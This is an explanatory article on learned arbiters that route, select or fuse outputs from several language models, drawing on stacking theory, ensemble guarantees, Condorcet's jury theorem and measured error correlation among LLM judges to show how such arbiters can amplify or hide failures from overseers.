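# Learned meta-models that arbitrate among component systems, and the risks for oversight

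## What does a learned arbiter decide, and what could go wrong?

Many AI products contain several language models, the *components*, and another trained model, the *arbiter*, that chooses which component answers, or which output or mixture of outputs goes to the user. The user normally uses a single chat window or programming interface and need not know that a choice was made. Statisticians have long used a version of this idea called *stacking*, in which a second-level model learns from the predictions of first-level models. In the newer version, the components are whole general-purpose systems, often from competing companies, which their makers replace every few months.

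Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a help assistant on three models: a small, cheap one, a mid-priced general-purpose one, and an expensive one that works at length before it answers. A customer types, "Can I take ibuprofen with my lisinopril?" Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and can harm the kidneys in some patients, so a good answer includes a warning. Suppose the two larger models would give the warning and the small one would just say yes. The question is short and looks easy, so an arbiter that chooses a model by apparent difficulty would send it to the small model, and the customer would not get the warning.

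An *overseer* is a person or body responsible for noticing and correcting the system's failures. Here, that might be the chain's head pharmacist, the software vendor or a health regulator. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes *oversight* from control. In that paper, control operates before or during use and aims to prevent failures, while oversight focuses on detecting failures, remedying them or creating incentives against future ones. A rule that keeps drug questions away from the small model would be control, and a pharmacist's weekly reading of past answers would be oversight.

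They also list what an overseer generally needs to understand: the system's inputs and outputs, its design and components, how the subsystems interact, and how the whole responds to different kinds of change. An arbiter adds to most of these items. A head pharmacist who knows all three models well also needs to know which model gets which question, because the assistant's behaviour depends on that too. An arbiter that screens answers can count as part of the system or as a separate check on it, just as a factory's quality check can count as part of the production line or as a separate inspection. Manheim and Homewood argue that where an external system controls the output, the evaluation has to cover both together. For the pharmacy, that means testing the assistant as a whole, as well as any tests of its three models.

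### Routers, selectors and fusers

Arbiters act at different times, which determines what information they have. A *router* acts before any output exists, picking one component based on the request and usually the earlier conversation. Only that component runs, so routing is fast and uses little compute, but the choice relies on a prediction. Nothing in the ibuprofen question shows that the small model will get it wrong, and nobody learns what the other two models would have answered unless someone deliberately runs them too.

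A *selector*, also called a reranker, chooses among finished outputs. All three models answer, the selector scores each answer, and the customer receives the highest-scored one unchanged. This gives the arbiter far more information but requires three model calls instead of one. The score is the weak point, because developers often train scoring models on human preferences (records of which of two answers people liked better), and people who don't know the pharmacology may well prefer the cheerful yes.

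A *fuser* reads several outputs and writes a new one. It could combine a warning from one output with the plain wording of another. It could also drop the warning or, unlike a router or selector, introduce an error that was in none of the outputs.

Some systems mix these. A *cascade* tries a cheap model first and calls a stronger one only if the first answer looks doubtful. vLLM's *Micro-Agent* (2026) describes routing features for the open-source vLLM software, including a cascade that starts with a smaller or cheaper model and checks whether the answer is confident enough before spending more. This works only if confident answers tend to be correct, and a model can confidently say yes when it shouldn't.

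What an arbiter learns depends on what its developers reward, and the cleanest signal is measured correctness. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Tokyo startup Sakana AI used this signal to train a router called Fugu. The developers ran every model in the pool several times on questions with known answers and averaged each model's scores on each question. They then turned the averages into target probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each average (divided by a constant called the temperature) and rescales the results to sum to one. Hypothetical averages of 1, 0.5 and 0 with a temperature of 0.5 give targets of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Fugu learned to match such targets, so it learned to give nearly equal probabilities to models with nearly equal scores. In a second stage, the developers generated slightly altered versions of the router, ran them on whole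 multi-turn coding tasks, and blended the versions that finished the most tasks.

Correctness labels require questions with checkable answers, and much of what people ask has none, so developers also use other signals. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 router partly on user behaviour, such as when people switched models. *Intelligence Efficiency*, from the data-software company Snowflake, describes a second model that evaluates each completed task, with the evaluations feeding back into later routing. The router can then pick up the grading model's blind spots. Commercial routers usually also weigh cost. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says its router aims to choose the cheapest model that "still produces comparable results" for the request.

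All of these signals come from particular collections of requests. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the requests an arbiter receives in use and those in its training data. A router trained mainly on coding and mathematics requests has to extrapolate when someone asks about the blood pressure drug lisinopril.

### Arbiters on the market in late 2026

Routing is now an ordinary commercial product. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, reported that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, for more than $8 billion. OpenRouter had 8 million users and 400 models in May. Trained arbiters are somewhat less widely used than these figures suggest, because OpenRouter's users can also name the model they want.

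The internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare launched its Auto Router on September 30. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that evaluates a request's complexity and balances expected output quality against price. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the classifier also scores ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. A stakes score is the right signal for routing the ibuprofen question. Practitioners have questioned how well the router works over a long agent session. One possible problem is that the dangerous step may be a short, routine-looking request that arrives many turns after the one that revealed the stakes. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost.

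Microsoft describes the model router in its Foundry platform as a lightweight machine-learning model, not a large language model, trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. According to Microsoft's November 2026 update, *Model router in Foundry Models*, the router starts with more than 40 models and discards any that cannot serve the request, for instance because it contains an image. It then ranks the rest by how well each would probably answer, and picks one based on whether the customer has chosen quality, cost, or a balance of the two. In a preview feature, the router may also keep a conversation on its current model if the estimated quality is comparable to the alternatives. This saves money because that model probably still has the earlier text in its cache.

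The models available to a router change over time. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reported on a release that added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and dropped four older models. With automatic updates on, customers don't need to change their code after such a release, but their application can start behaving differently even though nobody at their company did anything. Customers who dislike this can restrict the router to an approved list, which keeps new models out until someone adds them.

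Fusers are harder to find, especially trained ones. OpenRouter's *Fusion* sends a prompt to a panel of models in parallel. A judge model then describes where their responses agree, where they contradict each other and what they miss, and uses that analysis to write the final answer. Users can choose the judge, which suggests that it is a general-purpose model following instructions, not one trained to fuse responses.

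Fugu-Ultra, which Sakana AI launched alongside Fugu in June 2026, is probably the closest system to a trained fuser. Its trained part is a language model that writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies a subtask, the component that will do it, and the earlier results that component may read. The output of the final step is the answer, so the text that reaches the user comes from a component rather than the planner. During training, a plan earned 0 if the software could not parse it, 0.5 if it was well formed but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right. The planner therefore learned how to combine outputs from whether its plans led to right answers.

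The lists of readable results preserve some independence between components by keeping their work apart. When components could see everything that earlier ones had done within the same plan, they followed the approach of the first to act, a problem that the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* calls orchestration collapse. The lists don't prevent a mistake that all the components would have made independently, and as The Decoder (2026) observed, the system still depends on the models in its pool.

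### Inherited, amplified and hidden failures

Here, a failure is any output that an overseer would want corrected. An *inherited failure* is a component's failure that reaches the final output. An *amplified failure* is one that occurs more often in the final output than it would if the system picked a component at random for each request. A *hidden failure* is one that overseers are less likely to notice, or to trace to its source, because of the arbiter. An arbiter can make failures less frequent but also harder to notice or trace. For example, it might halve the number of wrong answers but leave the remaining ones so scattered that nobody finds the cause.

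A system's failure rate can depend heavily on how the arbiter chooses between components. If component A fails on 4% of requests and component B on 10%, choosing between them by coin toss gives a 7% failure rate. A router or selector could do better or worse than that, within a range that depends on how often A and B fail on the same requests.

Suppose first that A and B never fail on the same request. Out of 1,000 requests, A fails on 40, B fails on a different 100, and both succeed on the other 860. The final failure rate is 0% if the arbiter always picks a component that succeeds. If it picks the failing component whenever there is one, the rate is 14%, which is worse than either component alone. Now suppose that B fails on every request where A fails. Both fail on 40 requests, where the arbiter's choice makes no difference, and only B fails on another 60. The final failure rate is then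 between 4% and 10%, whatever the arbiter picks.

A *shared error* is a mistake that several components make on the same request. Let *s* be the percentage of requests on which both components fail. Exactly one of them fails on 14 − 2*s* percent, and the arbiter's choice matters only on these contested requests. If the arbiter picks the failing component on a fraction *q* of them, the final failure rate in percent is *s* + *q*(14 − 2*s*). A random pick has *q* = ½, which gives a failure rate of 7% for any *s*. So the arbiter does worse than a random pick exactly when it chooses wrongly on more than half of the contested requests.

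The table also includes a case in which A and B fail independently, so both fail on 0.4% of requests. The *oracle* is an imaginary arbiter that picks a component that succeeds whenever there is one.

| Overlap of failures | Oracle | Random pick | Worst possible arbiter | Contested requests the arbiter can get wrong and still match A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 0% | 7% | 14% | 29% |
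| Independent | 0.4% | 7% | 13.6% | 27% |
| All of A's within B's | 4% | 7% | 10% | none |

The last column gives a stricter comparison than choosing between components at random. An operator can always send every request to the *best single component*, the one with the best average result, which here is A, with a 4% failure rate. An arbiter with a final failure rate of 6% does not amplify failures overall by the definition above, but the product would still fail less often if it used A alone. If B also fails on every request where A fails, no router or selector can fail less often than A. The remaining reasons to use one are things like price and speed, and many customers knowingly accept that trade-off.

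The limits in the table hold only for arbiters that pass on a component's output unchanged, because a fuser can write a wrong answer from two right ones, or occasionally a right answer from two wrong ones. The overall failure rate can also fall while one kind of failure becomes more common. For example, a selector that learned from human preferences might amplify confident wrong answers while removing enough clumsy ones to lower the overall rate.

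An overseer also has to measure the failure rate, and product design affects how easy that is. Microsoft's router names the chosen model in every response, so the pharmacy could see that the small model handled the ibuprofen question. By default, Cursor turns its router on for team plans and hides the chosen model. Cloudflare offers a monitoring view that highlights requests a cheaper model might have handled equally well. According to the company's release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *AI Gateway Updates & Release Notes* (2026), this view relies on the same signals as Auto Router, so using it to check the router partly means checking the router against itself. If those signals rate the ibuprofen question as simple, the router sends it to the small model, and the view could list the same question as a potential saving for a pharmacy that had been paying for the expensive model.

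## What does the theory of stacking guarantee?

Statisticians and computer scientists have studied trained second-level models since the early 1990s, mostly with components that predict a number or a category. They have proved that such a model can match or beat the best single component under certain conditions. A chat assistant rarely meets all of these conditions, and the ones it fails to meet are a good guide to where its arbiter could do harm.

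### Learning from held-out predictions

Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, set out the general procedure:

1. Set aside part of the training data and train every component on the rest.
2. Record each component's predictions for the cases set aside. Each case becomes a training example for the second-level model, with the components' predictions as the input and the correct answer as the target.
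3. Repeat with other parts set aside until every case has had its turn, then fit the second-level model on all of these examples.
4. Retrain the components on all the data. For a new case, give their predictions to the second-level model, whose output is the final answer.

One of Wolpert's illustrations has five training cases, each consisting of three numbers and their sum. The sums are 0, 1, 3, 3 and 3. Suppose one component is a lookup table that stores its training cases and returns 0 for anything else, and another has learned to add but is always 1 too high. On their training cases, the lookup table makes no errors and the adder has a squared error of 1 each time. A second-level model fitted to those predictions would rely entirely on the lookup table, which is useless for new cases. On held-out cases, the lookup table returns 0 and has an average squared error of 5.6. A second-level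 model fitted to these predictions would rely on the adder instead, and could also learn to subtract 1.

The same thing happens with less extreme components. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (Chen, Klusowski and Tan, 2023) considers a series of regression models, each containing all the terms of the previous one plus some extra ones. Choosing the weights that minimise error on the training data puts all the weight on the most complex model, because it fits that data best. Sollich and Krogh likewise warn that setting weights by training error can easily lead to overfitting.

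People who build arbiters for language models can't easily follow this procedure, because other companies trained the components. For instance, if one of the models in Fugu's pool had been trained on some of Sakana's scoring questions, its scores would be too high for the same reason as the lookup table's, and the router would learn to send it similar questions. The scoring questions have to be new to the components, so keeping some out of the router's training doesn't solve this.

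Wolpert pointed out that two familiar methods, picking the component with the lowest held-out error and simply averaging all the components, are special cases of stacking. Wolpert called the second-level models in both "extraordinarily dumb" and expected more sophisticated ones to do better, perhaps much better. But Wolpert also described many of the design choices as "black art" and conceded in a footnote that there are no guarantees and that one component used alone will sometimes do better than stacking.

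Later researchers often got good results by keeping the second-level model simple. Chen and colleagues recount that Leo Breiman made stacking practical in 1996 by using a weighted sum of the components' predictions with no negative weights. In Breiman's experiments, the weights summed to about one, which keeps the final prediction between the lowest and highest component predictions. The stacked model consistently had a lower error than the component with the lowest held-out error. In *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, Ting and Witten got the best classification results when the second-level model used the components' confidence as well as their predicted categories.

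A more flexible second-level model can perform worse than a simpler one. *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features* (2026) combined six models that predict whether one road crash will lead to another. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In one of three settings, a linear second-level model scored 0.658, barely above the 0.657 of a plain average, while XGBoost, a much more flexible method based on decision trees, scored 0.619. XGBoost also scored below the linear model in the other two settings.

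### Why disagreement helps an average

Averaging works as well as it does for a reason that Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, expressed as an exact formula. Suppose several components each predict a number and the system outputs their average. Then:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the components − spread of the predictions

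The spread, called the ambiguity, is the average squared difference between the components' predictions and their average. To derive the formula, we write each component's error as its difference from the average plus the average's difference from the truth. Squaring this sum gives the two squares plus a cross term. The components' differences from their average add up to zero, so the cross term disappears when we average over components. The formula also holds for a weighted average if the weights sum to one.

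If the truth is 10 and the predictions are 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Both predictions are 3 away from their average of 11, so the spread is 9, and the squared error of the average is 10 − 9 = 1, lower than that of either component. If the predictions are 13 and 15 instead, the squared errors average 17 and the spread is only 1, so the squared error of the average is 17 − 1 = 16. That is worse than the component that predicted 13, whose squared error is 9. Whenever the predictions differ, the formula guarantees that the squared error of the average is lower than the mean squared error of the components, but it doesn't guarantee that the average beats the best component.

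The squared error of the averaged prediction is never greater than the components' average squared error, which is the expected squared error of a component picked at random. Averaging therefore can never amplify squared error in the sense defined earlier, but it can still amplify failures. Suppose two components predict 10 and 18, one of them is exactly right, and a failure means being more than 3 away from the truth. Averaging cuts the expected squared error from 32 to 16, but it raises the failure rate from 50% to 100%, because the average, 14, is 4 away from the truth.

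An overseer can calculate the spread without knowing the right answers. Since the squared error of the average can't be negative, the components' average squared error must be at least as large as the spread. If two components predict 8 and 14, for example, their squared errors average at least 9, whatever the truth is. Close agreement gives no such information, because predictions of 13 and 15 are close together but can both be wrong. Researchers have to measure how often language models agree on a wrong answer.

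The formula applies only when a system averages numerical predictions. It could cover a panel of models that each estimate a patient's risk, but not routers, selectors or fusers of text.

### The super learner guarantee

*Super Learner* (van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard, 2007) gives the best-known guarantee for trained combinations. Its method is stacking with a second-level model that minimises a stated loss, such as squared error, on held-out predictions. Roughly, its theorem shows that with enough data, the fitted combination does about as well as the best combination the second-level model could express. If those combinations include each component alone, as weighted sums do, the result is asymptotically at least as good as the best single component.

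An earlier theorem that they build on handles the simpler task of picking one of *K* candidates by held-out error. It compares excess errors, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible predictor:

expected excess error of the pick ≤ (1 + 2λ) × expected excess error of the best candidate + 2*C*(λ) × (1 + log *K*) / (*np*)

Here *n* is the number of cases, *p* is the proportion held out, λ is any positive number, and *C*(λ) is a constant that depends on λ. The last term accounts for the added error from choosing with limited data. It is inversely proportional to the number of held-out cases and grows slowly with the number of candidates, increasing by a factor of about 2.4 when candidates go from 10 to 1,000. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore advise including any sensible candidate. Their benchmark, which they call an "oracle selector", uses the same candidate for every case. It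 therefore corresponds to the best single component and is much weaker than an oracle that chooses separately for each request.

The theorem requires the cases to be independent draws from one distribution. Outcomes and predictions must lie within fixed bounds, so that no single error can be arbitrarily large. The number of combinations considered can grow no faster than a power of the number of cases, and the second-level model must minimise the loss in question. *Accurate cancer phenotype prediction with AKLIMATE*, which applies the method to genomic data, notes that stacking in general puts no restrictions on the second-level model and so lacks theoretical results of this kind.

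Van der Laan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems, each with 200 training cases and 5,000 test cases. This table gives the squared errors of some of the methods they compared, relative to ordinary linear regression, which scores 1.

| Method | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive regression splines | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
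| Polynomial search (D/S/A) | 0.22 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Random forests | 0.39 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Super learner | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The super learner matched or beat the best component every time, even though the best component differed between problems. The gains were smaller on real data, where the super learner tied with the best component in predicting diabetes progression and had a 13% lower error than the best one in predicting HIV drug resistance.

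Van der Laan and colleagues warn against using the fitted weights to infer which components the system relies on, because the weights are often unstable when the components' predictions are similar. On Problem 4, regression splines were the second-best component but got a weight of only 0.05, while ridge regression, barely better than the linear baseline, got 0.61. The combination was accurate, but its weights would have misled an overseer about the components.

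Ensembles outside the theorem's conditions can perform worse than their best component. In *Assessing win strength in MLB win prediction models* (2025), which predicts the winners of baseball games, even the best ensembles did slightly worse than logistic regression alone. These ensembles combined models by voting and averaging rather than with a second-level model trained on held-out predictions, so this finding doesn't contradict the super learner result.

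### When a good average hides a bad result

The guarantee covers only the average loss, as the developers measured it, over cases like those in the training data. If the loss counts a missing kidney warning the same as an awkward sentence, an arbiter can reach the best attainable loss while dropping warnings. The guarantee also no longer applies if the pharmacy's requests stop resembling the training data. Even if the loss and the data are right, the average can improve while results for some group of requests get worse.

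Suppose 1,000 questions include 100 about drug interactions. Component A handles those well, component B is slightly better on everything else, and an arbiter chooses between them. The arbiter sorts ordinary questions well, but it sends most interaction questions to B because they are short. The table shows hypothetical failure counts.

| | Ordinary questions (900) | Interaction questions (100) | All questions (1,000) |
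|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 54 | 5 | 59 |
| B alone | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Random pick | 49.5 | 12.5 | 62 |
| Arbiter | 18 | 15 | 33 |

Compared with A alone, the arbiter cuts total failures by 44% but triples failures on interaction questions. It also fails on those questions more often than a random pick would, so it amplifies failures within that group. An overseer who sees only the last column would probably consider the arbiter an improvement.

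Training would not favour this trade if the arbiter could recognise interaction questions and had seen enough of them, because sending them to A would also improve the average. The problem arises when the arbiter can't separate these questions from other requests, or when they are so rare that errors on them barely affect the training loss. The super learner theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only the best average that the chosen kind of second-level model can achieve.

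A stacked model's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a minority of cases. *Machine Learning Based Prediction of Surgical Outcomes in Chronic Rhinosinusitis* (2026) stacked six models, using a logistic regression trained on their held-out predictions, to predict how patients would fare after sinus surgery. The stacked model was right for 81% of test patients, but it identified 91% of those with the common outcome and only 40% of those with the rarer one. These figures imply that about 81% of the patients had the common outcome, so always predicting it would have been just as accurate. Stacking didn't help the minority here, and a single neural network did better both overall (85%) and on the rarer outcome, which suggests that the data allowed somewhat better predictions.

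Ensembles can also widen the gap between groups while helping everyone. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) found that adding members to ensembles of neural networks raised accuracy but reduced fairness between protected groups, often because the group that was already better off gained more. It also found evidence that the networks' predictions varied more for some groups than for others. That would matter, at least for squared error, because Krogh and Vedelsby's formula shows that the gain from averaging, compared with a typical member, equals the spread of the members' predictions. A group on which the members hardly disagree therefore gains hardly anything.

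Combining models can also protect accuracy on rare cases. *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) started with models adjusted to do better on rare cases, which usually makes them worse on common ones. Averaging an adjusted model with an unadjusted one kept much of the improvement on rare cases and recovered some of the loss on common ones. A plain average did best, and a weighted one never beat it. The developers had deliberately included a component that was good at rare cases, and the average always used it. A trained arbiter could learn to ignore such a component if rare cases counted for little in its loss.

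### Training the arbiter and its components together

In stacking, the second-level model does not influence how the components learn. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, instead trained the arbiter and the components together. Their arbiter is a *gating network*, which takes the input and gives each component, or expert, a probability of handling it.

Earlier designs blended the experts' outputs, so each expert learned to cancel the errors left by the others, and many experts took part in every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead required each expert to produce the whole answer. An expert's responsibility for a case increases if it does better than the current weighted average and decreases if it does worse. In the version that worked best, an expert's share of the learning on a case is proportional to its current probability times e^(−*d*²/2),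 where *d* is the distance between its output and the correct one.

This rule lets an early preference reinforce itself. Suppose the gating network initially gives equal probability to two experts whose outputs are 1 and 2 away from the correct output. The closer expert gets 82% of the learning on that case. If the gating network then raises that expert's probability to 82% and nothing else changes, its share on the next pass is 95%. The other expert now learns very little from such cases, even if it would have become better with more training.

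In the experiment, systems of four or eight simple experts learned to tell four vowels apart, using data from 75 speakers. All the experts began with a similar mix of errors and moved towards the same compromise, until small differences between them led them to specialise in different pairs of vowels. In every run, the gating network ended up giving all but two or three experts a probability of practically zero for every case. This did no visible harm, since every system got 90% of the test cases right. Ordinary neural networks of similar size did equally well but needed about twice as many passes through the data. Two or three experts were probably enough for so simple a task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gating network ever excluded an expert that would have been useful.

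Commercial routers mostly choose between models that are already trained and don't improve by being chosen. But a router that learns from its own traffic can lock in early preferences, because it gets results only from the components it picks. If a component that succeeds 90% of the time fails on its first two requests, a router that always picks the component with the best record might never try it again. Sakana avoided this in Fugu's first training stage by running every model on every question. A router trained on user behaviour, as OpenAI's partly is, may be more prone to this, though occasionally picking a component at random would reduce the problem.

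### Predicting the payoff of an ensemble's choices

A person relying on an arbiter may also want to know how good its choices will be. In *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization* (2025), Globus Harris, Gupta and colleagues study models that predict quantities, such as investment returns, and recommend the action that looks best given those predictions. Each model's predictions imply a payoff for the action it recommends, so an obvious way to combine the models is to follow whichever one predicts the highest payoff.

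A combined system that picks the recommendation with the highest estimated return favours models that happen to be too optimistic. Suppose two models each recommend a portfolio that will actually return 10. Each model's estimate is 8 or 12 with equal probability, independently of the other, so both are right on average. The higher estimate is 12 three times out of four and 8 otherwise, so it averages 11, although either portfolio would return only 10. With five such models, the highest estimate would average almost 11.9.

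Globus Harris and colleagues correct the models' predictions before comparing them. Their algorithm looks for sets of cases on which a model's predictions are too high or too low on average, including the cases where that model predicts a higher payoff than the others do, and shifts the predictions to close the gap. This can change which model predicts the highest payoff, so the algorithm repeats the search. Every shift lowers the model's squared error, so the process has to end. Afterwards, the system's average payoff is roughly what it predicts, and roughly at least as high as any of the corrected models would achieve alone. However, the corrected models may recommend worse actions than the originals, because more accurate predictions don't always lead to better decisions.

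A second method needs only the components' recommendations. It trains a single predictive model and corrects it on groups of cases defined by each component's recommendation and by the model's own. The resulting system does roughly as well as every component, even within each of those groups, so it offers some protection that a guarantee about the overall average does not. It may fall further short in rarer groups. Because the groups are defined by recommended actions, they may not match the ones an overseer cares about, such as patients with kidney disease.

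Both methods assume that the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data. Changing the components can also break the guarantee, even if the requests stay the same, because the corrections were fitted to the original models. When a vendor replaces a model in the pool, the predicted payoffs may be wrong until someone has collected enough outcomes to correct them again.

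## What happens when the components make the same mistakes?

If all three of the pharmacy's models wrongly classify ibuprofen as safe to take with lisinopril, no router or selector can give the customer the right answer, however well it is trained. The agreement would also make the answer look safer than it is, because most people trust advice more when three advisers give it. How much more they should trust it depends on how independent the advisers are.

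### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about groups that vote on a question with two options, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right and that the voters are *independent*, so one voter's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (with an odd number of members), and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right in a larger group.

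To see why, add two voters to a group with an odd number of members. The new voters change the result only if the correct side was one vote short and both are right, or if it was one vote ahead and both are wrong. Multiplying out the probabilities shows that the first case is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely as the second, so adding voters helps exactly when *p* is more than one half.

Majority voting can increase failures on the kinds of request that most components get wrong, even while it reduces failures overall. If each voter is right 68% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 76% of the time and a majority vote of nine about 87%. At 40% accuracy each, a majority vote of nine is right about 27% of the time.

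These figures assume that voters make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 20% of questions contain a trap that leads every voter to the same wrong answer, and that each voter independently gets 85% of the other questions right. Each voter is still right 68% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.85), but a majority of nine is now right 79.5% of the time instead of 87%, and adding more voters could not raise that above 80%.

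### An early warning from software engineering

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable in the way Condorcet's theorem suggests. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978.

Suppose three versions each fail on one input in 10,000. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in 100 million. But suppose that when one version fails, each of the others has a 1% chance of failing too. Two or more then fail together on about three inputs in a million, a hundred times as often as an engineer who assumed independence would expect. Voting still cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 33 compared with a single version.

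In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them through a million tests. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence predicts. Some proponents of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it.

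More testing may not show whether a particular system's components fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. In the example above, an engineer would need hundreds of millions of tests to see even a handful of the joint failures that independence predicts.

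Writing several versions of a program is expensive, so the method was used mostly in safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code, people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. But versions from one model, or from several similar ones, may well share more faults than the programs written by 27 people did.

### Nine judges, about two votes

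Developers often use language models as judges to label data or grade other models' answers. Some use a panel of judges, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the judges on such a panel are. The panel had nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In effect, the judges were components and the majority vote was an arbiter with no training.

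The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, each item is two sentences, and the judge decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations. Every item also has labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct.

For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. The correlation between two judges' records, φ, is 0 if their errors coincide only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always err together. A formula from survey statistics then converts the average correlation into an *effective number of votes*, meaning how many independent voters would carry as much information as these correlated ones:

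*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

If each of the *k* judges' votes has variance σ² and the average correlation between pairs is φ, the average of the votes has variance σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. The average of *n* independent votes has variance σ²/*n*, and setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the formula for *n*_eff. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

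Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would be if the judges erred independently. The simulation drew each judge's votes at random, using that judge's measured rates of each kind of mistake on easy, medium and hard items. The table compares this estimate with the real panel's accuracy. It also includes RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which the judge must pick the better one.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
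|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes of nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The prediction for MNLI is higher than Condorcet's 87% partly because wrong votes can split between two wrong labels. The real panel scored 22 points below that prediction. It practically tied with its best judge on MNLI, leading by two items in 1,000, and did clearly worse than its best judge on the other three datasets.

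The nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of such items, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it appeared. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. An overseer who reviewed only the disputed items would find most of the panel's mistakes but miss the 29 on which all nine judges agreed.

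Some of the shared errors may be due to doubtful labels. All nine judges were marked wrong on 51 MNLI items, but on 22 of those, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the label counted as correct. Doubtful labels can't explain all the shared errors, though, because the correct choices on RewardBench don't come from a split human vote, and the panel had even fewer effective votes there.

Errors could also coincide because some items are hard, even if the models aren't otherwise similar. To check this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for humans explains little of the original correlation. Some items may be hard for models in ways that human disagreement doesn't capture, and this test can't rule out that explanation. Whatever the cause, shared errors have the same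 effect on an arbiter that only counts votes.

The effective number of votes measures redundancy and doesn't determine accuracy. The nine hypothetical voters who all fall for the same traps have an error correlation of 0.53 and only 1.7 effective votes, yet voting raises their accuracy from 68% to 79.5%. Kohli's judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, and voting added only 4.5 points. Nine effective votes is also an unrealistic target. When Kohli drew ten human labels per item independently from the recorded ones, the formula gave only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, because some items are harder for everyone.

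Using judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. Pairs from the same company had an average error correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

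### Hundreds of models, and newer ones

The result doesn't depend on those nine judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, assembled 32 judges for the same three language tasks and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The panel's vote shares matched those of the 100 human labellers as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels per item would. They estimate that adding unlimited similar judges would raise this only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

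In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in more than 350 models. They measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which excludes cases where the models agree because both are right.

| Question set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
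| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (Hugging Face) | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

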